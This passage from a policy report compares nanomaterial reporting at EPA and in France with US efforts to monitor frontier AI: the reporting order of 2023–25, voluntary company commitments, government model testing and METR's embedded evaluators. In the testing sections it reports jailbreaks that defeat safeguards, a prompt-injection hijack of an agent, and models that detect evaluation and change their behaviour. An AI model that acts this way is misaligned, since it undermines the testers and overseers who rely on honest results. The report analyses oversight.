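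EPA held its first public meeting on the idea in June 2005 and launched the programme in January 2008. It had two tiers. In the Basic Program, companies reported information they already had, such as a material's properties, uses and hazards, and their measures to protect workers. In the In-Depth Program, they would pay for new tests under a plan agreed with EPA. The agency contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

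According to EPA's interim report, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2009), by December 2008 29 companies and associations had reported 123 materials to the Basic Program, and four companies had joined the In-Depth Program. Participation was narrower than these totals suggest, because one supplier, Strem Chemicals, accounts for about half of the materials in the report's list of participants, and many of the 123 materials existed only for research.

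EPA compared the submissions with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products whose makers said they contained nanomaterials. It concluded that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials probably on the market. This estimate is rough. The catalogue included foreign suppliers and did not separate research samples from commercial products, which makes the gap look larger, but both lists also omitted some materials. Coverage was somewhat better when counted by chemical. The submissions covered 28 of the 91 chemicals that EPA identified as probably being sold in nanoscale form, but they indicated commercial production for only 15 of those 28.

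Most submissions described a material's properties and uses, but very few included the information EPA most needed, such as a study of the material's toxicity or of what happened to it in the environment.

EPA nevertheless judged that the programme "can be considered successful". It had obtained information within a year that it would not otherwise have had, and learned how companies handled the materials. EPA conceded in the same report that important gaps remained and that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, stressed the failures, pointing out in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) that the submissions covered less than a tenth of more than 1,000 materials.

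Both judgements are defensible because the programme had two purposes. Officials used it to learn what kinds of nanomaterial existed and what to ask on a reporting form, and a few dozen willing companies may be enough for that. But they could not use it to identify which products were dangerous.

### Why companies stayed out

The experience of the companies that took part suggests that concern about confidentiality was one reason others did not. EPA let companies mark information as confidential, and two participants kept even their names off the published list. EPA reported that other countries' voluntary schemes had shown the need for confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. When Britain's scheme opened, edie's *Defra seeks to clear up tiny problem* suggested that organisations that had paid for expensive work might hold back.

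Reporting also took time. EPA estimated that each response under the later compulsory version would take an average of 164 hours, or about $12,700 at the labour costs it assumed. That is trivial for Dow or BASF, which both took part in the voluntary programme, but not for a start-up selling one kind of nanotube.

The third risk was attracting a regulator's attention. EPA found that 18 of the reported materials might be new chemicals, which companies must notify EPA about before manufacturing. Technology Law Source's *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009) remarked that several participants should be relieved that EPA's report did not count as a regulatory finding. EPA also used what it learned to identify and pursue several companies that should have filed notices for their nanotubes and fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules). This was proper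 enforcement, but it meant a company could get into trouble by volunteering while a rival with the same problem went unnoticed because it had not reported.

A collective action problem underlies all three concerns. If companies report honestly, the public may trust the industry more and the government may write better rules, but every company gets those benefits whether or not it reports. Suppose a report costs the company that writes it $12,700 and is worth $100,000 (an invented figure) to the whole industry, shared equally.

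| Companies in the industry | Author's share of the benefit from its own report | Author's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20,000 | $7,300 |
| 20 | $5,000 | −$7,700 |
| 100 | $1,000 | −$11,700 |

In the industry of 100, no company gains by reporting, although each would be far better off if all of them did. A mandate solves this problem because each company can expect its rivals to report too. It also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of disclosing, though a leaked trade secret still hurts its owner.

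Nor did silence count against a company. When about nine in ten products go unreported, an official cannot infer much from one company's absence.

### The American mandate, nine years later

In January 2009 EPA said it would consider using its legal powers to require reports and tests. In June 2010 it still intended to issue new rules by the end of the year (Technology Law Source's *GAO Provides Recommendations Regarding EPA's Effort to Regulate Nanomaterials* (2010)). EPA proposed the reporting rule in April 2015 and published the final version in January 2017, nine years after the voluntary programme began. The rule took effect that August, and companies had another year to report the materials they were already making.

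The Environmental Defense Fund (2017) blamed the delay on opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government "at every step". It was not a neutral source, since it advocated for the rule, but the objections on record were substantial. Companies argued that the law allowed EPA to ask about chemicals but not about different forms of the same chemical. EPA replied that it could require any report it reasonably needed.

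They also disputed what a company would have to report. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) covers a material only if its small size gives it new properties and those properties are a reason for making it that small. A company that changes its process must report the result as a separate form if the average particle size and at least one other listed property change by more than seven standard deviations. For example, if a powder's surface area is 50 square metres per gram, with a standard deviation of 5, it has to change by more than 35 square metres per gram to meet the second condition.

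The rule requires companies to report what they know or can reasonably find out about a material's identity, production, uses, releases and health effects, but it does not require testing. A company that never studied a material's toxicity therefore has no toxicity data to report, so the rule did not close the largest gap in the voluntary programme. The rule exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million and small quantities made solely for research. Companies must normally give 135 days' notice of new forms, but they may start production before that period ends.

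EPA expected 2,681 respondents and a cost to industry of about $28 million in the first year. By May 2025 it had received 90 notifications in total (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*). In a later notice, EPA cut its estimate of potential respondents to 16, partly because it had received so few submissions over three years.

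On these figures, companies filed fewer reports under the mandate than under the voluntary programme. The comparison is unfair because the rule exempted companies from repeating what they had already volunteered and excluded the research materials that made up much of the earlier list. Even so, 90 is far fewer than EPA expected. Many companies may have qualified for an exemption, decided that their product's properties were not new enough, or ignored the rule, and the total doesn't show which. EPA had at least measured the gap in its voluntary programme by checking it against outside lists. A penalty for not reporting has little effect unless someone looks for the companies that failed to report.

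The older duty to notify EPA of new chemicals produced more. Bergeson and Hutton put the total at almost 300 notices for nanomaterials since 2005. EPA reviews these notices before production starts and can attach conditions, so the duty allows it to restrict companies as well as collect information from them. It has limited how companies use the materials, required protective equipment for workers, banned releases into rivers and lakes, and in some cases ordered tests of health and environmental effects (EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*). A company has a stronger reason to supply missing data when it needs permission to manufacture than when it is filling in a one-off form about an existing product.

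### France's register

France moved faster than the United States. It passed a law in 2010, issued the detailed decree in 2012 and collected the first declarations in 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form must declare it annually to a national register. The register received more than 3,000 declarations in its first year, but several can cover the same material because a manufacturer and its distributors may each declare it.

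Two design differences probably explain much of the contrast with the American total. The French threshold is based on the quantity of material, so low sales don't exempt a small company. Companies also declare every year, so officials can see whether use of a material is growing. In Whittlestone and Clark's terms, France monitors nanomaterials, while the United States mostly measures them once.

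### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI developers, like nanomaterial manufacturers, know far more about their products than officials do. Simple thresholds are also a problem for both technologies. Some US environmental laws apply only above a certain volume of a substance, but the danger of a nanomaterial may depend on the number of particles or their surface area, as the nanotechnology researcher Andrew Maynard explained in Chemistry World's *US congressional watchdog office warns that nanomaterials may be entering the market*. The training-cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar weakness. An AI regulator must also decide how much a developer can change a model before it becomes a new one, and the years EPA spent on its rule suggest that the regulator should not expect to settle this quickly.

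The biggest difference is the number of companies. EPA was trying to reach hundreds of producers, many of them small, and it did not have a complete list of them. Frontier AI has so few developers that an official could telephone all of them. With so few, a refusal to cooperate is conspicuous, and each developer has a larger stake in the industry's reputation (see the first row of the table). This makes voluntary information-sharing more promising for AI than it was for nanomaterials. But each refusal also matters more, because the missing company may have the most dangerous model. Disclosure could also cost a developer much more than $12,700 if it leaked trade secrets.

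AI developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities, whereas most nanomaterial companies apparently had not tested their products for toxicity. A rule that required reporting but not testing would therefore produce more information about hazards for AI than for nanomaterials, unless it led AI developers to test less.

Voluntary reports would be harder to check for frontier AI than for nanomaterials in one respect. EPA could estimate what companies had left out because the companies advertised their products. Nobody publishes a list of the models developers use only internally, so a government that relied on voluntary reports might not discover how much it was missing.

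The American timetable would also be too slow for AI. Nine years is longer than the history of OpenAI's GPT models, the first of which appeared in 2018. The delay over nanomaterials may have done little harm. EPA said in its interim report that no submission had yet revealed a risk that required it to step in, although it had too few toxicity studies to judge this well. A government that plans to start with voluntary reporting by AI companies could avoid the same delay by passing a mandatory reporting law at the outset, to take effect if, for example, too few companies had taken part by a fixed date. In 2005, EPA's advisers had named the participation rate as a test of the voluntary programme, but low participation did not automatically trigger a legal duty to report.

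## The US federal reporting requirement of 2023 to 2025

The United States moved much faster to require reports from AI developers than from makers of nanomaterials. On October 30, 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring the reports. The requirement lasted until President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

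### What developers had to report

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Officials cannot tell in advance which models will have such abilities, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department could change these thresholds as the technology changed.

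Developers had to tell Commerce:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from interference
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them against theft
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous, and what the company did about the results

Until NIST issued guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order did not require them to run such tests.

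Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had a separate duty to report each cluster's location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the training threshold. If a new cluster appeared in the reports and nobody had mentioned plans to train a model on it, officials could ask its owner about it.

Because the duty began with training, it also covered models that a company never released, unlike the monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark had proposed.

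### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. BIS sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the earlier survey as a pilot. The proposed rule set out this procedure:

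| What would happen | When |
|---|---|
| A company emails BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it plans in the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| BIS sends questions and the company answers them | Within 30 days of receiving them |
| The company completes any answer that BIS finds incomplete | Within 14 days |
| The company clarifies its answers if BIS asks | Within 7 days, unless BIS grants more time |
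| A company with nothing more to report confirms this | Every quarter for seven quarters |

The questions had to cover the subjects in the order, as well as other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security, so BIS could ask almost anything relevant.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all with ample resources, and that reporting would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. If five companies shared those hours equally, each would spend 1,000 hours a year, about half of one employee's working time. Winter and Bullock understate this work when they describe an occasional email, because they leave out the questions that would follow it. At the $77 an hour implied by EPA's estimate for nanomaterials, the total would be less than $400,000. Even at ten times that rate, companies that can afford to train these models would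 hardly notice the cost, so Winter and Bullock are right about the expense.

The penalties were small too. The maximum for wilfully ignoring a BIS survey was $10,000, a year in prison, or both, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, which doubted that the rule would have much force. On the figures above, the maximum fine was less than the cost of answering the questions, so the threat of prison was a better reason to comply.

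BIS also acknowledged that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so it was preparing mostly for models that did not yet exist. The threshold shared a weakness with the one in California's SB 1047, since a model trained with less compute could still be highly capable. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but only after learning of capable models below it.

### What companies and others asked for

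According to Winter and Bullock, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports, and also stressed that the government must keep the information secure. The security concern was reasonable, since BIS would have held a description of how every leading American developer protected its model weights.

Trade associations focused on how often companies would have to report. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and recommended annual ones. Because each report would cover plans for the next six months, reporting twice a year could still have covered every training run that went to plan, but annual reporting would have left half the year uncovered.

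Groups worried about catastrophic risk thought even quarterly reports might come too late. If a company decided on April 16 to start a training run, it would not have to tell BIS until July 15, and would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions. Officials might wait four months for details, by which time the company could have finished training. *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, recommended extra reports on significant surprises and a schedule based on how long large training runs usually take. Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed that companies disclose any unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. This would have sped up reporting more than any change to the quarterly schedule, although companies and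 officials would have argued about what counted as unforeseen.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, asked BIS to adjust the requirements for open-source models so the rule would not disadvantage them. Lighter reporting requirements might help a small developer, but notice before release is especially useful for open-source models because their release cannot be reversed.

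The proposed rule gave BIS little means of checking companies' answers. BIS could send back incomplete answers, but it could not easily recognise a complete answer that was wrong. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* suggested that BIS interview company employees every quarter and set up an anonymous channel for them to report concerns. The underlying statute lets the government inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposed rule included no routine inspections and no government tests of the models.

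### Could a defence production law authorise this?

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to help the government get military supplies from industry during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. BIS has long used this power to survey industries such as semiconductors and rocket propulsion.

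BIS therefore had to justify monitoring AI as a matter of defence supply. It argued that makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and security software were adopting AI, so the government needed to know whether American models would be available, reliable and safe from attack. BIS said the government also needed to prepare the defence industry for enemies who used such models. *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a legal commentary in Inside Government Contracts, suggests the government might have used the answers to identify models secure enough for military work.

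In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that the order exceeded the Act. Section 705 lets the government gather information only to carry out the Act's purposes, and presidents had mostly used the Act to relieve shortages of physical goods, from minerals to ventilators, whereas AI was not in short supply. Mehra thought the reports would do more to inform future regulation than to secure defence supplies. She added that courts might apply the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance.

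Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) had already answered some of these points in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense", which now includes protecting critical infrastructure. An interest in production can also include an interest in safety, because testing a product is part of making it. When BIS surveyed suppliers of the C-17 military aircraft in 2018, it devoted more than ten pages of its report to their spending on physical and computer security. Bullock and Winter, who later proposed radical optionality, both worked on the 2024 paper, so it is not an independent defence of their view.

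However, Bullock and colleagues also had doubts, because earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at a single point in time, whereas Biden wanted reports indefinitely. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected to using section 705 in peacetime to collect such data, saying it would intrude on the owners and employees of American businesses.

The government had the stronger reading of the text, at least for a single survey. Mehra concedes that the wording of section 705 is broad, and expects courts to defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. Much of what the order demanded would fit that description. She bases part of her case on the order's concern with discrimination and lost jobs, but the reporting section does not mention either. The case for permanent quarterly reporting was weaker because such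 reporting had no clear precedent. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the order's revocation six months later left courts with no reason to rule on the question.

Congress could have settled the matter by authorising the reports, as the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged. The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that Congress should consider reforms before renewing it, citing former senator Phil Gramm's description of the Act as potentially the most dangerous law in America.

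Some critics feared that reporting would lead to licensing. Bullock and colleagues give some reason for this fear by surveying existing laws that might help the government license the creation and release of frontier models. They suggest that officials could in theory use another part of the Act to reserve scarce chips for developers that met licensing conditions, though they call this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. No administration had used that allocation power since the Cold War. Section 705 itself only lets the government collect information. Mehra worried that compliance might delay new products, but companies did not need BIS approval to train or release a model.

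### What the government received

Companies filed reports, but the public knows very little about them. On the day BIS issued its survey, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a Stanford audience that the administration would use the Act to make companies disclose large training projects and safety tests, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). In a statement on the order's first year, the Department of Commerce confirmed that developers had told it about their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models.

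That statement is the best public evidence that the mandate worked. It is hard to reconcile with BIS's estimate that almost no model in use exceeded the threshold, unless companies reported tests of smaller models or of new, unreleased ones. The quarterly reports never began, because BIS had not finalized its proposed rule when Trump revoked the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS later abandoned the rule.

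Little is publicly known about the reports, largely because the Act prohibits the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from publishing what companies submit unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Someone used MuckRock, a website for public-records requests, to ask for the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others (MuckRock's *AI disclosures*). The request is unlikely to succeed, since BIS told companies in a letter about an earlier industry survey that even their participation was exempt from disclosure. Confidentiality probably made companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the reports were accurate or changed any decision.

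### What revocation cost

When Trump revoked the order, the government lost a legal right to hear about large training runs before they finished. If the quarterly rule had taken effect by April 2025, BIS would have received five rounds of notices by June 2026. These might have given officials earlier warning of Claude Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks, if its training had crossed the threshold and Anthropic had tested for that ability in time. The notices would not have given BIS the power to stop the model, but officials could have used the time to warn banks and other likely targets.

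Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, published in July 2026, suggests another loss. The previous month, Amazon had flagged a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that eventually led to the export controls on Anthropic. Officials and companies had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to cause alarm. An unnamed source told Axios that with such a standard, the government might have avoided the controls. Axios noted that Biden's order had required companies to share test results, including whether users could trick their models into bypassing safeguards.

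Those results would have helped officials see whether the weakness in Anthropic's model was unusual, but someone would still have had to set a standard for severity. That would have meant deciding, for example, whether a jailbreak that rarely works but reveals how to make a weapon is worse than one that always works but reveals only what is in a textbook. NIST's guidance on red-team testing might have made companies' results easier to compare, but the order did not ask for a scale of severity. Companies could not have seen one another's confidential reports, so BIS would have had to publish any standard it drew from them.

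A standard also might not have prevented the controls. Amazon found the jailbreak, so Anthropic's reports might never have included it. And the president's advisers might have ignored a standard, as they apparently ignored CAISI's tests.

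## Company commitments and government testing by agreement

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he left older voluntary commitments from AI companies in place. Seven companies had made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Without the order's reporting requirement, the federal government depended mainly on these commitments and a few testing agreements to learn about unreleased models.

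### The White House commitments

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, partly with outside testers, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, reward people who report security flaws, help users recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

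The July version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leader had promised nothing about its next model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text the companies had signed. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers counted evidence published up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

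The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with four. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to say little about its defences against theft. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own. The 17% is therefore weak evidence about security, but it does mean that outsiders could not tell whether most companies had kept this promise. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. Under Biden's reporting requirement, developers had to report in confidence on how they protected their weights, which is a better way to get this information.

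The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and they might have done most of what they promised anyway.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework identifying the risks the company would consider intolerable and explaining how it would test for them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks, but most other companies had not.

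*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
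|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and security | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks to look for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The absolute scores depend heavily on the comparison with older industries, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The field's youth is a weaker excuse for falling short of the last column, which shows that a company using the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

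The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for a government than the scores. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could become more dangerous without any of them breaching its framework. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. An official trying to hold a company to its framework would often struggle to say what counts as breaking it. California now requires large developers to have such frameworks, but a company can still comply with a vaguely worded one.

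Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not conduct, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework requires. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a full safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians said the delay broke Google's Seoul commitments, which carried no penalty for lateness.

Disclosure has also become less complete in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored companies out of 100 on what they revealed about how they build their models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall comes from new indicators and newly covered companies. But companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release, and a government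 would want to know about at least the last two.

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the newest set of promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

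The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it otherwise has the same weakness. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor what the companies do. As an easy remedy, Wang and colleagues had suggested that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing what it had done about each promise.

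### How testing by agreement works

Government testing lets officials examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's promises. But neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute can legally demand a model, so each has to negotiate access with the developer.

In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to their major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI before release (giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the British institute a model before release.

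The developer also chooses which version to hand over. Testers can use the finished model to learn what an ordinary customer could do with it, and a version without safeguards to learn what an attacker could do after defeating them or what the company's own staff could do with an internal copy. OpenAI has given the British institute versions without safeguards, along with unpublished details of how its safeguards work. It has also switched off some defences so that testers could examine the others separately.

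No law sets the length of a test. The June 2026 executive order on AI created a voluntary process that gives officials up to a month for testing, according to Newsday. The American and British institutes cautioned that they had limited time and finite resources for their first joint test, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024.

That test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. For the first three subjects, testers gave the model questions and practical tasks and compared its results with those of earlier models. To test the safeguards, they tried to get it to answer harmful requests. Jailbreaks that anyone could find online defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published their results four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Since other models had the same weakness, releasing this one probably added little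 danger, but the public could not read the findings beforehand.

When a test finds a problem, the institute tells the developer, and the developer decides what to do. Several findings have led to fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was working on, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to fixes. Anthropic said one jailbreak found by government testers had prompted it to restructure part of its safeguards.

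A mandate would probably not have produced these fixes any faster. OpenAI already wanted to keep attackers from taking over its customers' computers, and CAISI gave it expert help for free. The arrangement would be less dependable if a test suggested that a model was too dangerous to release, because the developer would lose revenue and perhaps its lead by acting on the finding. A voluntary agreement gives the government no power to make the developer act, and a developer that expected such a finding could decline the test.

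Models may also undermine testing. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories as the weakest design, although they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. Rost warns that these ratings are one person's judgement. A statute would improve on voluntary commitments, but it would not stop a model from behaving well only during tests.

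### What the institutes have learned

By the end of 2025, the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, it reported finding "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had examined. But they were becoming harder to find. Experts needed about 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they had needed for a model released six months earlier. The government could not have learned this from a company's announcement, because no company tests its rivals' unreleased models in the same way.

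CAISI has also tested models without needing the developer's permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its model weights. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. Government research can replace a reporting requirement fairly well for open-weight models, since officials can examine the weights for as long as they like, but the results come after anyone has been able to copy the model. It cannot replace a reporting requirement for a model that exists only on its developer's servers.

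CAISI's $15 million budget limits how much of this work it can do. The Institute for Progress thinks it needs $84 million, more than five times as much. ABC News puts the budget at $10 million, probably because that figure leaves out the loan. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. He also called CAISI "sidelined". Frazier is a libertarian, but like Winter and Bullock, he wants the state to have more expertise.

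CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026)). In June, a House committee approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Legal status would make the unit harder to reorganise or neglect.

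By August CAISI had stopped publishing its findings about particular models, and that month the White House decided not to publish its new framework for vetting models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (via ABC News). Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress test results to please the industry. Others expect the reporting arrangement to bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

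Some of CAISI's work still reaches the public through partners. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test that should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Other people can use a published test to measure models themselves, but they cannot learn from it what CAISI found when it tested the unreleased ones.

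Banks, hospitals and state governments have to prepare for what new models can do, and published findings would help them. Secrecy therefore does more damage than it would if only officials needed the information. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes the cars, publishes the data and sets the standards. CAISI tests some models but now publishes little about them and sets no binding standard.

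### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have gained deeper access to models than most accounts of government testing describe. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026. It could read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR gave each company a private report. The companies then decided which unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

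In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would go further and called on other frontier companies to do the same. Anthropic announced the first arrangement a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues.

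Anthropic cannot block publication of METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed (Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). In November, OpenAI made a similar arrangement with four outside assessors, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

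Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. A month before Anthropic published the terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it is not meaningfully independent, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

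The terms address part of this criticism, since Anthropic gave up its veto. METR also took no payment for its recent work at the company, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. But the objection about authority still stands. A bank inspector works for an agency that can punish the bank and cannot be dismissed by it. METR's staff are closer to well-informed auditors than to regulators, because METR can publish a warning but someone else has to act on it.

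### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors might advance faster than outsiders can follow.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI inside the company. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its conclusions rest on Anthropic's records and its employees' explanations of them (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

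METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result.

| METR's estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace compared with the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR |
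| Growth in Anthropic's combined benchmark score, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| The same growth under other reasonable assumptions | None given | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
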